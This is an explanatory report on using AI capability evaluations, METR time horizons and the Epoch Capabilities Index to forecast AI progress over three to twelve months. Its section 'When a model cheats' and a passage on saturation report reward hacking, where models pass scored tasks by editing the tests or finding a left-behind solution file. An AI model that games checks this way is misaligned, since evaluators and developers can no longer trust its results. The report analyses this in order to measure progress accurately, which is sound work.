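# Capability Evaluations as Forecasts of Near-Term AI Progress, and Their Strategic Value

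## What an evaluation measures and when it becomes a forecast

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, such as find the fault in a program or answer a graduate-level chemistry question. AI developers run these tests on each new model, and so do government institutes, universities and independent testing organisations. Each result describes one model at one date, but results from successive models also show how fast the technology is improving. Forecasters project that rate some months ahead to estimate what future models will be able to do. These estimates are useful to developers, who must decide well before the next model is ready what to build, how much computing power to buy and how to respond to a rival.

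How a system tends to behave is separate from what it can do, and needs its own tests. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of a model that helps a malicious user. Such a model has a dangerous capability even though it does what its user asks.

### From tasks to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can use it to compare systems. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score, and code is nearly as easy because it either passes its tests or fails them. An essay or a research plan needs a rubric, a written list of what an answer must contain to earn each grade, and testers often leave the grading to another language model. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises testers to check these machine grades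 against human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that the wish to automate can lead testers to measure what a machine can grade instead of the ability they care about.

How the tester handles the model can matter as much as the questions. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out a model's best performance. A model may need clearer instructions, more room to reason before it answers, or a scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, at first exploited only 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws (a common memory error in software) in one benchmark. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it had several. The paper concludes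 that an evaluation gives a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a failure may only mean that nobody found the right way to bring an ability out.

Elicitation can also inflate a model's score. A tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score stops rising has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. To address this, NAAIMES proposes splitting the tasks into separate sets: two to five tasks for a first look, roughly 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for a final run whose score the tester reports.

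Language models can answer the same question differently on different tries, so testers often allow several attempts per task. The meaning of the score depends on how they combine those attempts. A model that solves every task half the time scores 50% if the tester averages the attempts, but about 94% if a task counts as solved when at least one of four attempts succeeds.

There is sampling error too, because the questions are only some of those that the tester might have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the arithmetic. For n independent tasks that a model either passes or fails, with an average score s, the standard error is

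SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

and the 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. With 200 tasks and a score of 53%, that is about 7 points each way. Extra attempts narrow the interval, up to a point. In an example that Miller works through, where the model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the tasks, a second attempt at each task cuts the variance by a third. No number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, since the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Questions that belong together widen the interval: on DROP, a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found a correct standard error three times the naive one.

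Whether the choice of tasks counts as a source of error depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The error bars are larger for the wider population, so two models may differ clearly on the benchmark but not on that population. Forecasts usually concern the wider population.

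### From a score to a trajectory

Suppose a benchmark has 200 programming tasks, and four times in one year testers record the frontier, meaning the best result any system has achieved by that date. These numbers are invented.

| Month | Frontier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| January | 31% | 25–37% |
| April | 38% | 31–45% |
| July | 46% | 39–53% |
| October | 53% | 46–60% |

A buyer can learn from October's 53% that the best system still fails at nearly half of the tasks, but can't predict next year's result from that figure alone. Adding July's result helps little, because the 7-point gap is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 10 points if the two errors are independent. From January to October, though, the score rose 22 points, with a margin of error of about 9, and the results in between climbed steadily. An evaluation trajectory is a series of results like this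 one together with the trend fitted to it. The best-fitting straight line here rises 7.4 points a quarter and reaches 68% the following April. The sampling error on that figure is about 11 points either side, or somewhat less if every system answered the same 200 questions, because the four results would then share part of their error.

The same line reaches 83% by the next October and 112% a year later, which is impossible. A curve that flattens towards 100% would avoid this problem, but any curve adds assumptions beyond the measurements. A projection assumes that the measure keeps its meaning, that the causes of progress continue, and that testers will treat future models as they treated past ones.

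Measures most often lose their meaning through saturation, when systems score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Testers then write a harder benchmark, whose scores do not continue the old series. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a 2025 article in the newsletter Second Thoughts, argues that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the systems of 2027, because nobody had yet built benchmarks hard enough to challenge them. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by measuring the length of the tasks that AI completes, or by estimating one capability index from many benchmarks. Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with ability, as when benchmark questions leak into training data or a model finds a solution file that a tester left in the test environment.

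The causes of progress can weaken or strengthen without notice. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper extends that trend three years ahead, but calls the forecast naive and lists slower growth in computing power among the things that could change the trend. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, progress sped up. METR, an independent organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A projection based on the earlier rate would have been too low within a year. Data on training compute, the computing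 power used to build a model, would not have corrected the projection, since METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.

A sudden jump is harder to interpret than a steady change of slope. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored well above trend in 2026, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered whether an unusually large amount of computing power might explain it. If so, progress could fall back towards its older pace. The post found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, so the question stayed open.

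The assumption about testing conditions can change a forecast by 33 percentage points. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted scores for the start of 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults for a model to repair. It predicted 54% for general-purpose agents (models that act through tools over many steps) with little elicitation, and 87% for state-of-the-art agents. The forecast left out recent gains from letting models use more computing power on each answer, so the paper said it might be too conservative.

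### Why three to twelve months

Forecasts of this kind are most useful between about three and twelve months ahead. Within three months, the next model may already have finished training, and its developer can test it directly. Longer forecasts are less accurate because errors in the slope accumulate. In the invented series, the sampling margin grows from 11 points at six months to about 17 at twelve. A longer period also gives the benchmark more time to saturate and makes it more likely that a new training method will change the pace.

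The span covers roughly one or two model generations, although "generation" has no fixed meaning and the number that fit in the span may be rising. The Indian Express lists three Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. The span also matches the time in which people can act on a forecast. A team that needs six months to build a product will sell it on whichever model is available by then, so the current model's score is a poor guide to what the team should build.

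Safeguards also take time to prepare. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers' safety plans handle future models. Evaluators look for precursor capabilities, lesser skills that should appear before the dangerous ones, and the developer stops or adds protections once a model shows them. This approach depends on the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no method for predicting the gap's size or even establishing that it exists. They accept that a good track record could justify some confidence in evaluators' forecasts, but they saw no such record in 2024.

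### Scores, usable ability and release dates

People often say that AI "will be able to do" something by a certain date without saying which of three claims they mean. A forecast of a score predicts a result on a named benchmark under stated test conditions, for example that the best system will reach 68% by April. Anyone who has the benchmark and can run a comparable test can check it. A forecast of usable ability is about work, for example that by April a company will be able to hand routine software repairs to a model under light supervision. That depends on cost, reliability and the steps around the task, and a score may measure none of these.

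In biology, an accurate forecast of protocol-writing scores would have been a bad forecast of laboratory success. CSIS summarises research in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate laboratory trial of 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed the multistage work.

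A forecast of a release date predicts a company's decision. A developer may delay releasing a finished model to run more safety tests, or because it lacks the computing power to serve customers. The three Anthropic models were unreleased when METR reported on them in November 2026, but they were already speeding up the company's own research. The question of when an AI system will first reach a given capability level can therefore have two correct answers, one for internal models and a later one for publicly available models.

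### Who makes the forecasts, and from what data

Developers have the most information, including evaluation scores for unreleased models, results from training runs still under way, and records of the computing power, data and methods that went into each model. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that outsiders struggle to get a strong sense of how fast progress is accelerating because most research happens inside the leading companies.

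The evidence available to independent evaluators depends on what a developer agrees to show them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used METR's tests of public models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied internal estimates of progress and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let METR interview its researchers. Anthropic also had the right to redact, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have METR's main conclusions but cannot follow much of the reasoning behind them.

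Research institutes and individual analysts work mostly from public material, including published scores, release dates, and estimates of training compute where available. Pimpale and colleagues, for instance, tested their methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard. Other people can check the data and methods behind such work, unlike those behind a developer's private forecast, but institutes and analysts can study each model only once it is public.

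Forecasting panels are groups of specialists or practised forecasters who assign probabilities to set questions. They generally rely on the same public record, apart from anything a member knows from working at a developer. They can add judgement on questions that a fitted line can't address, such as whether a company will release a model it has already trained.

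## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI can complete

To get around saturation, METR's March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* proposed measuring tasks by how long they take skilled humans. A model's time horizon is the length of task, on this scale, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The paper used three sets of tasks. According to Second Thoughts, the easiest set contains 66 single steps from software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest, RE-Bench, contains research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours. This range let METR compare GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with models six years newer, and METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months.

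The first suite had 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that a program could score all of them. Automatic scoring also makes a task easier to train on. A time horizon therefore describes work of this kind, and a model may have a much shorter time horizon on other kinds of work.

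### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first times software engineers on each task, typically over about four attempts in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one engineer takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours, the square root of two times eight. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks in METR's later suite had no usable human time. For those tasks, METR used an expert's estimate.

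The model then attempts each task, usually eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. The time the model takes does not affect its horizon, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours. METR (2026) tried to correct this misreading.

METR next fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve, and here it falls from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

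success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human. METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the model's observed passes and failures most likely. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the predicted chance of success is σ(0), or one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Because some tasks closely resemble each other, METR groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A task in a family of 16 therefore counts a quarter as much as a task in a family of its own.

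The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first results for that model, which put the task length at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%. On a logistic curve in the natural logarithm of task length, these figures imply a slope of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would succeed at about 71% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 20-hour tasks. A user who needs four successes in five should plan around 27 minutes, less than a tenth of the 50% figure.

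### From horizons to a forecast

METR plots the horizons of frontier models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, which corresponds to exponential growth:

H(t) = H0 · 2^(t/d)

Here t is calendar time, H0 is the horizon at the start and d is the doubling time. As Nguyen and Fithian note, METR estimates each horizon without using the model's release date, so the exponential trend is a pattern in the results, not an assumption of the method.

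Suppose the frontier is 12 hours, METR's March 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table projects it forward using five different doubling times.

| Doubling time | Basis | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend since 2019 | 16 hours | 22 hours | 39 hours |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | 19 hours | 32 hours | 83 hours |
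| 4 months | Press figure, November 2026 | 20 hours | 34 hours | 96 hours |
| 3.6 months | Illustration, a tenth shorter than 4 months | 21 hours | 38 hours | 121 hours |
| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 24 hours | 50 hours | 206 hours |

The four-month figure comes from MIT Technology Review, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR published the other three trends together in January 2026. (Its exact figure for the full period was 196 days, which gives 23 hours after six months instead of 22.) These three trends differ mainly in when the fit begins, yet the fastest gives a six-month forecast more than double that of the slowest.

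A fit that starts in 2019 uses the most models, but it averages the recent pace with an earlier, slower one. A fit that starts in 2024 reflects the recent pace, but it uses far fewer models and depends heavily on the newest ones, whose time horizons are the least certain. METR gave a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, and that uncertainty alone means the six-month forecast ranges from 26 to 39 hours. METR gave no interval for the 89-day doubling time since 2024.

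More data on past models would narrow these intervals but would not settle which window to use. A forecaster who chooses the 2024 window assumes that whatever sped progress up will last through the forecast period. Less depends on that assumption over three months, when the forecasts range only from 16 to 24 hours, than over twelve, when the longest is more than five times the shortest. A single doubling time gives false precision for a plan that reaches a year ahead, so it is better to work out what the plan would look like under both a slow and a fast one.

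The newest point on the plot may also be out of date. METR posts its estimates on the web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warns that limited capacity can delay its measurement of a model or cause it to skip the model.

### What the 2026 revisions changed

In January 2026 METR replaced the original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and modified 53, bringing the total to 228. It generally removed or modified a task because its description was confusing, its scoring had errors or a model could easily pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

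The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, though METR carried over its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, which made the recent trends steeper by lowering values at the start and raising them at the end.

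None of those models had changed. METR's move to different testing software explains little of the difference, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on the new suite was 56 minutes with the old software and 57 with the new. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The effect on forecasts was substantial. If a model's horizon is 12 hours today, the projected horizon in six months is 38 hours using the old estimate of the doubling time since 2024, and 50 hours using the new one.

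A second revision, on 3 March 2026, corrected a mistake in the curve fitting, which had included a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a curve from following noise in the data, but this one made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks in the suite, so its curve falls to 50% only beyond most of the data, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. According to METR (2026), in a research note that month, the fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

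Cutting a horizon estimate by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The trend changes much less, because lowering the last point by 20% in a two-year series that doubles every 89 days lengthens the doubling time only to about 93 days.

### Few long tasks and rough human times

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ends. This made it hard to tell whether progress had sped up in early 2026 or the jump was a statistical artefact.

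METR obtains these intervals by randomly resampling task families, tasks and attempts from its data with replacement, then refitting the curve to each sample. The results for a strong model vary widely because they depend on which of the few long tasks each sample includes. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

RE-Bench's five tasks are public, as are 29 others in the suite, so METR recalculated the horizons with private tasks only. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 had passed every attempt at one of them, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the scores looked legitimate. METR suspected that the result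 simply reflected how much a handful of tasks can move a horizon.

The shape of the fitted curve also matters, and can make a model's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a pass, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few unexpected ones flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon and raises the 80% horizon.

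METR compared several kinds of curve by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. METR's figures imply a horizon of a little over 8 hours for Opus 4.6 on that curve, compared with 12 hours on the standard one. Both values are well within the published interval, but at a four-month doubling time the difference between them equals about two months of progress.

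The human times are also uncertain. METR measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In METR's March analysis, 80% of individual human times fell within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fell within a factor of four. These errors matter most for the longest tasks, because the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately those whose lengths METR overestimated. A model that solves them gets credit for more hours than it should.

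To gauge the effect, METR first capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. It then added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that the standard estimate for Opus 4.6 should be 25 to 40% lower. METR considered neither method conclusive, and in some simulations extra noise had no effect.

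*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) identifies a bias in the other direction. METR rewards its engineers for speed and averages only the successful attempts, so the measured times are shorter than a typical person would need. According to the paper, this has no clear effect on relative task lengths. If every length is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too low by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length is more serious for a forecast because it distorts the trend. Overestimating the length of the longest tasks is such an error, and it makes recent progress look faster than it was.

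Forecasters can convert an error in a horizon into an error in time by counting doublings. A range of 5 to 66 hours spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A forecast shouldn't rest on one model measured that loosely. Fitting a trend line to many models averages out some of the noise, so the line's value for today is a better starting point than the latest result. It can't average out errors that the models share, such as a wrong length for a task that all of them attempted.

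### When a model cheats

Because a program scores the tasks, a model can sometimes pass one by exploiting the scorer, for example by editing the test that its code has to satisfy. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR removes or fixes tasks that are prone to it, but strong models find exploits that the designers missed. An evaluator who discovers such an attempt can count it as a failure, count it as a success or exclude it.

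Small differences in the success rate become large differences in the horizon. A model with a slope of 0.6, close to that of Opus 4.5, might pass half of its attempts at 12-hour tasks without cheating, pass another 20% by cheating and fail the remaining 30%. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the horizon is 12 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating raises the success rate to 62.5% (50 out of 80) and the horizon to 28 hours. Counting them as passes gives a success rate of 70% and a horizon of 49 hours.

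The spread was much wider for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimated 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The lowest and highest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours, so the two higher estimates also depend on the shape of the curve beyond the range METR has tested.

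None of these rules is right in every case. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a pass credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out assumes that the model would have done as well on those attempts as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it is stuck. Forecasters need to know which rule an evaluator applied, and a trend is meaningful only if the same rule was applied to every model in it.

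### Whether every doubling is the same size

Fitting a straight line to METR's plot assumes that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is the same size as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the horizon by ten. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of the people who sit an exam and the difficulty of its questions together. If many strong models fail a task, it is hard, whatever its length in human time. In its simplest form, their model of the chance of success p is

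log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log t)

where α is a system's ability, β is a slope that all systems share, and f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's approach amounts to assuming that f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it take any smooth shape that never falls as tasks get longer. In a fuller version they also allowed for tasks that are harder or easier than their length suggests.

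The resulting curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A system that can handle 3-minute tasks therefore needs little extra ability to handle 30-minute ones, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the curves on task families left out of the fit, and the new curves were more accurate than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 period, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's published intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the reanalysis changes the earlier part of the trend more than its latest values.

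It also found that repeated attempts by one system at the same task provide less information than independent attempts would, because they usually have the same result. The attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they were independent. METR can therefore learn more from new tasks than from extra attempts.

*BRIDGE* (2026) had earlier used METR's data to fit a straight line relating task difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take, and the line accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty. The two findings are compatible, because a line can fit well across a range from seconds to many hours and still miss a flat stretch in the middle.

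Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they rescaled their ability estimates to METR's units, the results were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and closer to them than their own recalculated horizons were. METR's plot seems to track general ability at software tasks quite well, even where its conversion into minutes is wrong. A forecaster can therefore extend the trend with some confidence to predict ability. Predicting the horizon in hours also requires the conversion to hold at the new length, and there is no evidence about whether it does beyond the longest tasks in the suite. Difficulty might level off again above 30 hours, in which case the horizon would rise sharply with little real improvement. If difficulty instead rose more steeply, the horizon would grow more slowly even while ability kept growing at its usual pace.

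### Beyond the longest tasks

Four of the five six-month forecasts in the table above are longer than 30 hours. METR could not have checked those four with the task suite it used to measure the starting point, because none of the suite's tasks were long enough. METR had concluded by its February 2026 progress report that it needed to build much longer tasks (METR, 2026). The last model it added to the original plot was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, in May.

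Timing four human attempts at a 100-hour task takes 400 hours of skilled work, or ten working weeks, and failed attempts don't count toward the average time. Estimating the time takes much less work, which helps explain why METR relies on estimates most for the longest tasks, where it has the fewest measured times to check them against.

METR published its replacement on 20 November 2026, in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. The replacement adds open-ended tasks that require judgment, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

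The longer tasks allow longer time horizons to be measured, but the results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. When METR changed suites in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell by about a fifth, and it attributed the changes in individual models' horizons mainly to the new tasks and random noise. If a forecaster adds the November results to the older plot, part of any change in slope may come from the tasks rather than the models. METR addressed this problem in January by retesting 14 models on the new suite. A forecast that spans the November change also needs models tested on both suites, preferably including some from early in the trend as well as recent ones.

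## Forecasting benchmark scores from a combined capability index

A capability index combines existing benchmark scores into one number per model, which avoids the slow, expensive work of timing skilled people on long tasks. Forecasters extend the trend in that number, then convert the projected value into a predicted score on the benchmark they care about.

A single benchmark is poor for tracking long-term progress because it distinguishes models only within a narrow range of ability. OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the second was much more capable. OpenAI's o1 and o3, reasoning models that work through a problem at length before they answer, would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out that most benchmarks saturate within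 years or even months. Early on, a forecaster has only a few scores near zero, which give little idea of when scores will start to rise, and by the time the rise is clear, most of it has already happened.

### Joining the benchmarks

The paper joins 38 benchmarks with one equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons, C is the capability of an AI model, D is the difficulty of a benchmark, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that point. It is steep when the questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can answer most, and shallow when the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions.

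C, D and α can't be observed directly, so the paper estimates them together, choosing the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. This works because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks. Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, each with a slope of 1. Model X scores 27% on the easy one, so X is one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, since σ(−1) is 0.27. Model Y scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so Y is one unit above the easy difficulty and one unit below the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore two units harder. If model Z scores 73% on the hard benchmark, Z is four units more capable than X, even though X and Z have no benchmark in common.

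Overlapping results also determine the slopes. If other benchmarks put two models one unit apart, and those models score 27% and 73% on a new benchmark, its slope must be 2.

The real data include 1,324 scores for 179 models, less than a fifth of the possible pairings of models and benchmarks, and exclude any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The difficulty estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, because when nearly every model scores close to zero, a wide range of difficulties fits the results about equally well. According to the paper, its estimates for these benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, so a forecast based on them would predict progress later than it is likely to come.

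The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, because the equation uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Halving all of them and doubling every slope also leaves the scores unchanged. The paper sets the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The 66% difference is not meaningful, because it depends on where the zero is set.

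A single number per model also does not capture specialisation. Claude models tend to score higher than the equation predicts on SWE-Bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models score higher than predicted on GeoBench. Before forecasting a particular benchmark, it is worth checking whether the leading developer's models usually score above or below the equation's predictions.

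### The trend at the frontier

The equation contains no dates, yet the capability of frontier models rises almost linearly over time. Since 2023, the average rate has been 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To check whether a few benchmarks were driving this result, the paper refitted the equation 100 times on random subsets of the benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54, and 95% of the rates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The starting date makes more difference, since adding the sparse results from before 2023 lowers the rate to 0.42.

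Developers might also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which would raise the index without a matching gain in ability. The paper compared benchmarks that developers report in their own publications with benchmarks that they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks produced gaps that large about a fifth of the time. The result is weak evidence of tuning, but there is too little data to rule it out.

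At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028. Even a one-year projection can miss a change of method. In the paper, a line fitted to the results available at the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a record in that year was a reasoning model, and OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024. The paper uses the start of September as its cutoff because it is close to the worst case.

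The paper also estimates that if training compute were held constant, better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units on the index a year. The range is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5, because the estimate depends on three families of Meta's Llama models. Still, forecasters who expect compute growth to stall have reason to use a rate well below 0.55.

### From capability back to a score

A forecaster can predict a score by adding the expected gain to current capability and applying the equation again. For example, suppose the best model scores 50% today on a hypothetical benchmark with a slope of 4. In six months at the average rate, capability rises by 0.275 units. Multiplying this gain by the slope gives 1.1, so the forecast score is σ(1.1), or 75%. At twice the average rate, it is σ(2.2), or 90%. The table lists forecasts for other starting scores, calculated the same way.

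| Score today | In six months at the average rate | In six months at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% |

Doubling the rate adds 18 points to the forecast for the hardest of these benchmarks and only 3 points for the easiest. Faster progress is therefore easier to detect on benchmarks where models still score low or in the middle, but an error in the rate also changes the forecasts for those benchmarks the most.

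An error in the slope affects the forecast as much as an equal percentage error in the capability gain, because the equation multiplies the two. At the average rate of progress, a slope of 8 instead of 4 would raise the score from 50% to 90%, while a slope of 2 would raise it to only 63%. With the slope held at 4, the 95% interval for the rate of progress gives a range of 71% to 79%. For a new benchmark, the slope may therefore be the larger source of uncertainty.

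### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute where three of the paper's five authors work, publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the same equation with different units. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the Rosetta Stone paper, so one unit equals roughly 24 points, and 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year.

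The current version of the index publishes a 90% interval for each model's score, except for the two reference models, whose scores are fixed by definition. Each interval describes a model's position relative to those two. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Its score can change after release because each new benchmark result affects the whole fit, so forecasters who want to check their predictions later need to keep a copy of the data they used.

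WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4 points, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

The latest published rate of improvement for frontier models is 14 index points a year. Epoch AI calculated it from data as of 1 September 2026, using the models that had set a new record since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had improved by only 6 points a year, and their trend line is nearly 5 points below the point where the line for reasoning models starts. At 14 points a year, if a frontier model scores 50% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI, its successor six months later would score about 64% on WeirdML and 81% on ARC-AGI.

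The highest score in that dataset is 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Extending the line gives 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. The interval's 10-point width equals about nine months of progress. The line estimates where a new record would fall, which can differ from the best score available on a given day. In mid-August, the line stood at 164.5, but no model in the dataset had yet beaten Claude Fable 5.

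According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the four-month figure that the press reported in November 2026. The agreement is partly a result of the method, because the conversion came from comparing the index with METR's results.

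### Six ways to forecast a score

Forecasters can also skip the index and fit a curve directly from release dates to benchmark scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods to test whether using an index helps.

Two of the methods take one step. They fit an S-curve from an input x to the benchmark score, where x is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute:

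score = σ(ax + b)

The other four take two steps. They fit a straight line from the input to a general measure of ability, z, and then an S-curve from that measure to the score:

z = cx + d, then score = σ(ez + f)

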